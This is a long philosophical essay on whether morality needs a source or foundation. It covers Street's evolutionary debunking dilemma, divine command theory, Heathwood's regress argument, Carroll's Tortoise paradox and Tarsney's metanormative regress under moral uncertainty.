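The usual objection is that Enoch and Wielenberg rely on the kind of moral belief that is in doubt. Creatures who had evolved like lions could copy Enoch's argument by starting from the claim that it is good to have as many descendants of one's own as possible. They would conclude that their values, including their approval of killing stepchildren, were mostly right. The argument would reassure them as much as it reassures us, so it cannot show whose values are correct.

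But Street's demand may be too strict. We cannot show that our eyesight is reliable without relying on our senses at some point, and she agrees that we can test values only against other values. Enoch can say that he is explaining how moral knowledge is possible if realism is true, without trying to convince someone who doubts every moral belief. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma whether or not a certain normative claim is true, so the dilemma gives them no new reason for doubt. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, instead defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

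Street says that a good explanation of our values in terms of upbringing or culture, with no mention of moral facts, would raise the same problem as a Darwinian one. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) concludes that the evolutionary origins of our moral judgments mostly have no bearing on which metaethical theory is correct.

### Whether a theist has a better answer

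Street defines realism as the view that some truths about value are independent of *our* attitudes. Voluntarists are realists in this sense because they make duties depend on God's attitudes instead of ours, so they face the dilemma too. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 8.3.3, "Sharon Street"* says the danger is that we lose our entitlement to our moral beliefs once we learn that the processes that shaped them were probably unreliable.

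A theist can deny that evolution made our moral beliefs unreliable. If God wanted people to know right from wrong, he could have created a world in which natural selection would give them roughly the right values. The theist can still accept Street's scientific hypothesis. Our ancestors may have valued their children only because doing so helped them leave more descendants, and God may have foreseen this. For a voluntarist, God's will would then explain both our duties and our beliefs about them.

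This is an advantage for someone who already believes in such a God, because it explains what Enoch has to attribute to luck. But the theist must know that God wants us to have true moral beliefs, and she cannot infer this from God's goodness without relying on her own ideas about what is good. If natural selection produced those ideas, Street can question them too. The theist also has to explain why God let us evolve a tendency to mistreat outsiders. She may say that he left us to correct some of our values ourselves, just as Enoch says that we have to correct the errors natural selection left us.

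### The coherent Caligula

In 1990, the philosopher Allan Gibbard described an imaginary man, named Caligula after the Roman emperor, who values torturing other people above everything else. Caligula knows all the relevant facts, has consistent values, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On Street's view, nothing in his standpoint counts against torture, so he has most reason to torture people.

Street accepted this result in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), named after Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. Street thinks such characters seem irrational mainly because we don't imagine them in enough detail. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Richard Chappell's reply, describes one way to fill in the details. If the man starts to mind Tuesday's pain at midnight, his desires before and during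 Tuesday conflict, and he may have to plot beforehand to make sure that he suffers that day.

Real tyrants usually care about things besides cruelty, such as their reputation or their families, so they often have reasons against it that they ignore. A perfectly coherent Caligula would seem alien by comparison. Street is not praising him when she says he has good reason to torture people, though it can sound that way. Everyone else can still have excellent reasons to lock him up, because torture conflicts with their values.

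Critics are not satisfied, because they are surer that Caligula has a reason not to torture people than of any theory about where reasons come from. Parfit makes a similar objection that doesn't involve harming others. He thinks everyone has a reason not to want agony for its own sake, even someone who wants it more than anything else. In *Grounding practical normativity*, Chang (2013) considers two replies. One is that such people are so rare that a theory need not give the right answer about them. She compares this to a utilitarian defending his theory by saying that punishing an innocent person will rarely produce the most happiness. The other is that such people would be too different from us for our intuitions about them to be reliable. Chang answers that we can easily imagine a recognisably human person who wants to be in agony for the next thirty seconds.

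How much this matters to the regress argument depends on what people want from a foundation for morality. Some want it to be true that Caligula is making a mistake. Realists and voluntarists can both say that he is, but Street can't. Others want something that would change his mind, and nobody can promise that. Caligula could learn that God forbids torture and not care. Fear of punishment might stop him, and Street could agree that it gave him a reason to stop, but only as a way to avoid punishment.

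Street therefore rejects the first premise of the argument for a lawgiver, that some moral truths are objective. She can do so without saying that everything is permitted, because most people's values rule out a great deal. Someone who finds her verdict on Caligula incredible has a good reason to think that moral truths don't depend on human attitudes. But that person could agree with Ross that the duty not to injure others is self-evident, and the example gives no reason to base morality on God's commands instead.

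### Yudkowsky's stone tablet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, discussed the demand for an outside foundation in a series of essays in 2008. In "The Moral Void", he asks readers to suppose that an objective morality exists outside human minds, perhaps written on a stone tablet, and that it requires them to kill people. He asks why they should obey it and what they would have wished the tablet to say, and suggests that they could do that instead.

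The objection about terrible commands raises the same worry about God, but Yudkowsky's example applies to any external authority, including the realist's moral facts. A realist can reply that the example describes something impossible. If killing innocent people is necessarily wrong, a tablet inscribed with an order to do it would be mistaken, like one inscribed with the claim that seven is not prime. A believer can say, like Adams, that the order did not come from a loving God. Both replies are consistent, but they support Yudkowsky's point that we would judge a supposed authority by the values we already have. They also show that his point is about how we recognise moral truths and leaves open what makes them true.

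In "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom", Yudkowsky makes a similar point about reasoning in general. Someone who asks why the future should resemble the past has to answer with a mind that already learns from experience. He concludes that we should examine our minds as critically as we can, even though we have to use those same minds to do it. He thinks this examination may lead us to change some of our beliefs, so it doesn't amount to accepting whatever we already believe.

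Yudkowsky's view of Caligula differs from Street's. He imagines creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps and consider a heap correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. In his view, they have no mistaken beliefs about what is right, because they are asking a different question. The human word "right" refers to a standard that includes life, happiness and fairness. So torture is wrong even if Caligula doesn't care, and it would still be wrong if a pill made everyone enjoy cruelty.

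In 2006, Street discussed views on which our actual values fix what we mean by "good". These views face much the same problem that Horgan and Timmons's second Earth raised for Boyd. Creatures with other values can fix the meaning of their own word in the same way, and then neither group can accuse the other of getting the facts wrong. On Yudkowsky's view, we can truly say that Caligula acts wrongly, but this may be no more of a criticism from Caligula's standpoint than "a heap of eight pebbles is incorrect" is from ours.

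### Reasons that people create

Chang thinks that people can create some of their reasons by an act of will, but only within limits set by reasons they did not create. She thinks someone can make a consideration a reason by committing herself to it, much as parents make it true that their son's name is Winston by deciding to call him that.

She calls reasons that don't depend on our will "given" reasons, and she prefers to trace them to normative facts rather than to desires. Given reasons always have priority. An act of will can create a further reason only when they have "run out", which can happen in two ways. First, neither option may be better, even though the two are not exactly equal. Suppose Jane is choosing between becoming a painter and a banker. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in banking would make it the better choice, but it may well not. Second,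 one option may be better, but there is no definite answer to how much better it is.

Reasonable people can disagree about Jane's choice. A realist who thinks she ought to become a banker may eventually have to say that this is just how things are. On Chang's account, the given reasons leave the choice open, and Jane has made financial security a reason for her by committing herself to it. Jane may not realise she has done so, because she likes to think of herself as an artist.

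In Chang's other example, a man can spend a holiday bonus on a new laptop or give it to the charity Oxfam. If the given reasons favour Oxfam, he can make the laptop's extra speed matter more by committing himself to it, but he still ought to give the money away. If the given reasons don't settle the choice, his commitment may.

This limit answers the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to Korsgaard. If reasons come from the will, a Mafioso could apparently give himself a conclusive reason to shoot a rival in the kneecaps. On Chang's view, he can give himself *a* reason to do it, but that reason cannot outweigh the given reasons against it. Chang also counts the choice between caring for one's family and serving one's country as a hard case. She could therefore agree with Taylor that Sartre's student had not invented his mother's and his country's claims on him, and with Sartre that the student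 still had to decide.

Two regresses threaten the idea that people create reasons. First, someone can ask why she should create a reason at all instead of tossing a coin. Chang answers with a given reason, such as the value of control over one's life. Second, Jane, for example, can ask why she should commit to financial security and not to art. Chang says this question makes no sense because such commitments are by nature not guided by reasons. But Chang allows that an observer could sensibly say Jane had more reason to commit to art, so it is unclear why Jane couldn't ask herself the same question.

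Even if Chang is right about commitments, her account leaves open whether given reasons have a source. It may be more useful to a voluntarist who wants to explain how God could choose some duties without choosing all of morality. On this view, God could create a duty where his given reasons had run out, as with Scotus's day of worship, but he could not make cruelty right.

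## Since 2012: whether any theory can give morality a source

Craig complains that atheist realists leave values without a foundation, and some realists have more or less accepted the charge. Shafer-Landau allowed that constructivists can say what makes moral judgments true, by pointing to someone whose attitudes make them true, while realists have no general answer. In 2012, Heathwood replied that this concedes too much, because anyone who believes in moral truths, including Craig, has to leave at least one of them unexplained. He concluded that no theory can give all of morality a source.

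He uses "source" to mean another truth that makes a moral truth true. God is not a truth, so God cannot be a source in this sense, but "God has commanded people to keep their promises" could be.

### The moral truth that a command theory leaves out

Ross held that promising to do something gives a person a prima facie duty to do it, and that nothing explains this principle. For example, the woman who promised to drive her friend to the airport has a prima facie duty to drive her there. A voluntarist thinks God's command explains the principle, and Heathwood is willing to suppose that it does.

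The explanation works only if divine command theory is true. Heathwood splits the theory into two claims. The first is that God has commanded every obligatory act. The second is that any act God has commanded is obligatory in virtue of that command. The second claim has the same form as Ross's principle, since both state that a moral condition holds in virtue of a non-moral one. Ross's principle is plainly a moral claim, so Heathwood concludes that divine command theory is one too, and we can then ask what makes it true.

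A voluntarist may answer that God does. The series then runs as follows:

1. People ought to keep their promises because God has commanded them to.
2. That is an explanation only if the command theory is true.
3. Suppose the command theory is true because God has declared it true. That is an explanation only if a *meta*-command theory is true: if God declares the command theory true, then it is true in virtue of that.
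4. The meta-command theory tells us when a certain moral claim is true, so it is a moral claim as well. If God is its source too, there must be a meta-meta-command theory, and so on without end.

Heathwood argues that the regress also applies to a single general principle meant to cover the whole series, that whatever God declares to be so is so because he declares it. "Whatever" includes moral claims, so this principle has moral content and needs a source like the others. He makes a similar reply to Murphy, who in 1998 described a version of the theory on which God has the power to bring about normative facts, and none exist before he wills them. Heathwood replies that God can have that power only if it is already true that, if he wills that people should keep their promises, they should. Schroeder had used a conditional of this kind to show that voluntarists need no earlier *duty* to obey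 God, but Heathwood argues that they still need an earlier moral truth.

The voluntarist could also appeal, as Craig did in 2018, to a command to obey all of God's commands, and say that this command makes the theory true. But this command creates a duty only if God's commands create duties, which is the claim it was supposed to explain. Heathwood adds that if one truth holds in virtue of another, the second cannot also hold in virtue of the first.

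Cudworth had made much the same point to refute voluntarism, but Heathwood does not think it refutes anything. He says voluntarists can consistently accept their theory as a moral truth that nothing explains, and he thinks they should.

### When an endless series is a defect

A stubborn voluntarist might accept the endless series of command theories. Heathwood compares this to explaining what holds up the earth by an endless stack of turtles. He also argues that joining all the theories in the series with "and" produces one enormous moral truth that has no ground. God could try to ground it by declaring it true, but that would require yet another principle, and nothing would ground that one.

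The argument is too quick. Philosophers usually hold that a conjunction is true in virtue of its parts. For example, it is cold and wet today because it is cold and because it is wet. So the enormous truth is grounded in the theories that make it up, and each of those is grounded in the next. The voluntarist still lacks a *non-moral* truth that explains why the series as a whole is true.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the series was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on regresses gives the example of Anne, who borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who has borrowed it from someone else, and so on forever. If the chain ended, the last person would be a bag short, but because it never does, Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought existence could not arise this way. He believed that if every object got its reality from its parts,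 and they got theirs from smaller parts without end, nothing would exist.

Ricki Bliss, a contemporary metaphysician, disagrees. Each person in the chain really has had the sugar, and we can say where each one got it. We can't say why there is any sugar in the chain at all, but an account of who borrowed from whom isn't meant to explain that. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it makes it active. They could all be active or all be passive. If they are all active, we can explain why each one is, and the only thing left unexplained is why the row is active rather than passive.

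In some endless series, even this question has an answer. Bob Hale distinguishes explanations that pass a property along from those that do not. If a statement is necessary because it follows from another necessary statement, it gets its necessity from that other statement. By contrast, the series "it is raining", "it is true that it is raining", "it is true that it is true that it is raining" never ends, but every member is true because of the weather, and none depends on the members after it.

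The series of command theories and the series of values and meta-values are both like the sugar. The meta-command theory can make the command theory true only if it is true itself. Likewise, if loyalty has authority only because some higher value has authority and passes it on, then an endless series of values leaves unexplained why anything has authority at all. Such a series could satisfy a person who wanted only to know why loyalty matters. But the argument for a lawgiver depends on treating an endless series of values as a failure, so its defenders cannot consistently accept an endless series of command theories in order to answer Heathwood.

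Some philosophers object to endless series because they are extravagant. Daniel Nolan thinks a theory that rests the Earth on two turtles is worse than a theory with one, that three turtles are worse still, and that infinitely many are the limit of "an increasing sequence of absurdity". David Lewis, by contrast, thought that adding more things of the same kind doesn't make a theory worse. Ross Cameron prefers theories on which everything depends on something fundamental, because they give one unified explanation in place of infinitely many separate ones. This is some reason to prefer a stopping point, but the stopping point could equally be a basic duty to keep promises.

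An endless series can also have a foundation. Cameron (2022) points out in *Supplement to Infinite Regress Arguments* that everything can ultimately depend on something fundamental even if some chains of dependence never end. A voluntarist could therefore say that each of the infinitely many command theories depends on God as well as on the next theory. Heathwood would ask which principle connects God's will to all of them, and that principle would be a moral truth outside the series.

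### Agreements, feelings and desires

Heathwood argues that secular constructivists cannot give the same reply, because they would not want to take its first step, applying their theory to itself. A contractarian holds that breaking promises is wrong because rational people would agree to rules against it, but she presumably does not think that these people would also agree on contractarianism as one of their rules. A sentimentalist holds that a character trait is a virtue because people approve of it. He does not claim that sentimentalism is true because people approve of it, and many people who approve of honesty have never heard of the theory.

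Goldman could give no reasons for our most basic concerns, but he had replied that his opponents cannot explain objective values either. Heathwood points out that Goldman's side also leaves unexplained why wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it.

Theories that reduce moral properties to other properties seem better placed, because they can explain their own principles. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that values are exactly the things we would tend to want to desire in ideal circumstances, which is close to the definition Moore used to illustrate his open question. Lewis held that being a value and being something we would want to desire are the same property. That identity explains why the two always go together, whereas Ross has no similar explanation for his principle about promises.

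Heathwood asks what explains the identity, and he approaches the question through geometry. To be a triangle is to be a three-sided polygon. What makes that true? He considers three answers:

- **The meaning of "triangle".** Facts about English explain why the *sentence* is true. But triangles would still have been three-sided polygons if nobody had ever spoken.
- **The nature of triangles.** This repeats the claim that we wanted to explain.
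- **The parts of the property.** Perhaps being a triangle is made up of being a polygon and being three-sided. That may be a real explanation, but it is one truth of geometry explaining another.

He concludes that the claim about triangles may well be a brute fact. If it is, so are Lewis's claim about value and the claim that to be obligatory is to be commanded by God.

### Whether an account of duty is itself a moral claim

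A reductionist could agree that the identity has no explanation but deny that it is a moral truth. In that case every *moral* truth might still have a source.

Heathwood gives several reasons for counting Lewis's identity as a moral claim. Together with ordinary facts about what we would desire to desire, it implies that certain things are valuable. Anyone who asserts it seems to be taking a stand on what matters. A moral nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value, could not accept it. And we would count the claim that pain just is the firing of certain nerve fibres as a claim about the mind.

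The point about nihilists does not apply as neatly to voluntarism. Nearly everyone agrees that there are things we would desire to desire, so they cannot accept Lewis's identity and remain nihilists. But an atheist can accept that to be obligatory is to be commanded by God, and conclude that nothing is obligatory. This does not show that the voluntarist's identity is morally neutral, because a nihilist who believed that nobody had ever made a promise could accept Ross's principle in the same way, and that principle is clearly a moral one.

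Heathwood mentions a comparison with law that might help his opponents. It is a legal truth that jaywalking is illegal in Los Angeles, but a lawyer doesn't need to know what it *is* for something to be illegal there, which is a question for philosophers of law. Heathwood thinks ethics is different, because a complete expert on ethics would have to know what makes acts right. He denies that there is a separate "philosophy of ethics", though many people would say that metaethics is one.

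Heathwood's comparison with realism doesn't depend on where we draw this line. Suppose that principles linking the moral to the non-moral are not moral claims. Then Ross's principle about promises isn't a moral claim either, and he can explain the woman's duty completely by her promise and a principle that is not a moral truth. He can do the same for gratitude, justice and the rest of his list. So either both sides have unexplained moral truths or neither does. To resist this, a voluntarist has to find a relevant difference between "to be obligatory is to be commanded by God" and "if you have promised, you ought to keep your promise".

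### Essence as a stopping point

One candidate is that the first claim states a thing's essence, meaning what it is to be that thing. Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2014 that such truths, which he calls "autonomous", do not call for grounds. He thinks they lack grounds in the way that arithmetic lacks causes. Nothing caused two and two to make four, but no cause is missing, because arithmetic is not the sort of thing that has causes.

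Fogal's example in *Varieties of Normative Explanation* makes this plausible. If asked why some people are attending a conference, we can answer that they are at a formal meeting to discuss topics that interest them all, and that any such meeting is a conference. Someone who then asked why such meetings are conferences would probably not have understood what a conference is.

If Dasgupta is right, Heathwood can still say that some moral truths have no ground. But a truth could lack a ground in two ways, only one of which would leave a gap in our understanding. This would help anyone who reduces duty to something else. Adams could say that his account of wrongness ends in an essence, and Boyd could say the same about goodness.

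Ross would find this harder. Heathwood suggests that Ross could say it is "of the nature" of prima facie duty that promises give rise to one. But according to a definition of non-naturalism that Fogal takes from Stephanie Leary, who follows Gideon Rosen, the essences of some moral properties do not specify any non-moral conditions sufficient for having them. A non-naturalist of this kind cannot derive the principle about promises from the essence of duty. The principle would be a further truth that needs an explanation and has none.

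Realists may not mind, since many already think that basic moral principles can go unexplained. Fogal argues that people feel moral facts must depend on other facts because they are thinking about particular cases. If a boy kicks a cat for fun, something must make his act wrong, and it would be bizarre to say that it just is wrong. It seems much less bizarre to say that suffering just is bad.

Dasgupta's distinction also doesn't help decide between reductive theories. Only *true* claims about essence are exempt from explanation, and voluntarists, naturalists and constitutivists disagree about which ones are true. The correct claim would need no further ground whichever it is, so the exemption can't settle their disagreement.

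### What is left of the appeal to simplicity

Someone who accepts Heathwood's argument could still prefer the theory with the fewest unexplained moral truths. Divine command theory seems to need only one, whereas Ross listed seven duties. Heathwood agrees that constructivists may have this advantage over Ross, but says it is only a difference of degree. The advantage disappears when the rival is a realist with a single basic principle, such as a utilitarian. Wielenberg's earlier comparison of his own list with Craig's supports a similar conclusion.

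Most recent voluntarists are left with at least two unexplained moral truths, because their command theory covers only obligation. Heathwood says that Adams's separate account of goodness leaves God's goodness unexplained. A secular theory can also have as few as two unexplained moral truths.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Heathwood's series arises because each explanation relies on a principle, and he then asks for the source of that principle. Lewis Carroll's dialogue about logic, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), suggests that it can be a mistake to treat a principle as one more item in a series. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report, in an introduction of the same title, that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime but that philosophers now regard it as a classic.

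The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a scrap of geometry in his notebook:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and Achilles must use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, because he has not yet granted D, that if A, B *and C* are true, then Z must be true. Achilles adds D, and the Tortoise asks for E. Months later they have written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million to come.

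Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* describes the usual lesson, that axioms are not enough without rules of inference. Achilles goes wrong when he adds C as another premise, because the Tortoise can ask what connects the longer list to the conclusion. A person who reasons from A and B to Z *uses* a rule and doesn't have to believe anything about it first. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, writes that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

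Achilles loses patience and appeals to an authority. He says that if the Tortoise accepts A, B, C and D, Logic will take him "by the throat" and force him to accept Z. The Tortoise answers that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, and it becomes step E. If God commanded the Tortoise to accept Z, the Tortoise could write that in the notebook too, and ask why he must accept Z given A to E and the command. A lawgiver, even a divine one, cannot give someone the ability to follow a rule by issuing another rule.

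This helps the woman who promised to drive to the airport, up to a point. She believes that people ought to keep their promises and that she made one, so she concludes that she ought to go. Someone who insists that she also needs a rule for applying that principle, and another for applying the rule, is making the Tortoise's demand, and she can ignore him. But her neighbour, who values his comfort, may reject the principle itself, like a reader who doubts A, and Carroll's dialogue doesn't help against that objection. Leff's "sez who?" is usually a challenge to the principle itself.

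A similar issue arises for explanations. Fogal notes that philosophers disagree about whether a general principle is *part* of what explains a moral fact or merely "backs" the explanation. Suppose Billy's act is wrong because he kicked a cat for fun and because kicking cats for fun is wrong. If the principle were just another fact like the kick, we might need a further principle to connect both to the wrongness, then another to connect all three, and so on, as in Achilles' case. Fogal avoids this regress by treating the principle as the connection between the kick and the wrongness, so nothing further has to connect it.

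Heathwood can accept this, since he is asking what makes the connecting principle true, and a connection can have or lack an explanation of its own. A bolder reply would be that nothing is left to explain. Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset have argued that when one fact grounds another, it also grounds the fact that it does so. God's command to keep promises would then explain both the duty and the fact that the command creates the duty. If divine command theory only summarized many facts of this second kind, it would need no separate source.

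That depends on whether moral principles are summaries. The philosopher Martin Glazier, whose account Fogal adopts, thinks they are not. We explain why a crimson barn is red by a general connection between being crimson and being red, whereas a summary would be true because of the barn and other crimson things. If moral principles are also general connections, Heathwood's question about them remains. If they are summaries, Ross can give the bolder reply too, and say that the woman's promise explains both her duty and the fact that promising created it. He would then have a complete explanation without God. So Heathwood's claim that morality *could not* have a source is open to doubt, but his claim that constructivists and voluntarists have no advantage here over realists looks secure.

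### Not knowing which principle to follow

People who believe in moral principles are often unsure which ones are true, and a regress threatens them as well. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that only results matter, as Moore believed, and a 30% chance that promises also matter in themselves, as Ross believed. She has made a promise, and breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it. Suppose also that we can score her options on one scale, as follows:

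| | If Moore is right (70%) | If Ross is right (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | 10 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Break the promise | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

One rule for such cases, called My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory one thinks most likely to be true. Under this rule, she should break the promise. Another is to choose the option with the highest expected score, which in her case means keeping the promise. So she needs to know which of these second-order rules to follow. If she is unsure, she seems to need a third-order rule, and she will probably have doubts about that one too.

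Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns this into an argument that at least one rule applies to people whatever they believe about it. He considers a reasoner with unlimited time and computing power, so that the cost of thinking cannot excuse her from going on:

1. Suppose that no rule applies to someone who doubts it unless a higher rule tells her how to take account of the doubt.
2. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about the rules at every level.
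3. So there is never anything that she may rationally do.
4. That is absurd, so at least one rule must apply to people who doubt it.

Some philosophers have tried to stop the regress without accepting this conclusion. The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that the rules at higher and higher levels eventually agree if each level has finitely many rules and every rule scores all the options on a shared scale. Each score must also fall strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Tarsney objects that familiar rules break these conditions. For example, My Favorite Theory gives keeping the promise a score of 0, which is the lowest available rather than a score in between.

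Sepielli suggests that people can act on a rule as long as they are not *consciously* in doubt. For example, he would not bet his life on which strings a guitar has, but he can play a chord without hesitating. He admits that this explains how people can act, but not whether they are being reckless.

Tarsney himself stops the regress at the second level. He thinks being rational consists in responding properly to one's beliefs about what there is objective reason to do. Philosophers call this the enkratic principle, and he treats maximising the expected score as a convenient way to make it precise. In the example, the woman rationally ought to keep her promise even if she believes in My Favorite Theory, because that belief is about which choices are rational and gives her no further reason to think that breaking the promise would be a good thing to do.

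Others would stop the regress one level lower and hold that people ought to follow the true moral theory, whether or not they can know which it is. Tarsney answers with a case from Abelard Podgorski. A man thinks two moral theories equally likely. He can play safe, for a score of 0 on either theory, or take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory scores the outcomes 1 and −2, and the second scores them −2 and 1. The gamble has an expected score of −0.5 on either theory, so following the true theory means playing safe, whichever theory that is. But suppose he also knows that the first outcome will occur if and only if the first theory is true. Then the gamble is certain to score 1. If he ought just to follow the true theory, he ought to play safe even though he knows that option is worse.

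The case is persuasive but unusual, since moral theories seldom carry information about how gambles will turn out. A more practical difficulty is putting theories as different as Moore's and Ross's on one scale. Tarsney treats doubt about this as further moral uncertainty. If the woman doesn't know whether Ross's view makes the promise worth 10 or only 2, she can count these as two theories and divide her 30% confidence in Ross's view between them. If she were sure the figure was 2, Ross's view would contribute only 0.6, and she should break her promise.

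Tarsney's regress is about what it is rational to do and leaves open what makes moral theories true. It ends in something people don't choose, since the enkratic principle applies even to those who reject it, but that principle is not a person or a command. Learning that some philosophers base all duties on God's will would not help the woman either. If she found their view fairly plausible, she would add a column for it to her table and still need a way to weigh it against the others.
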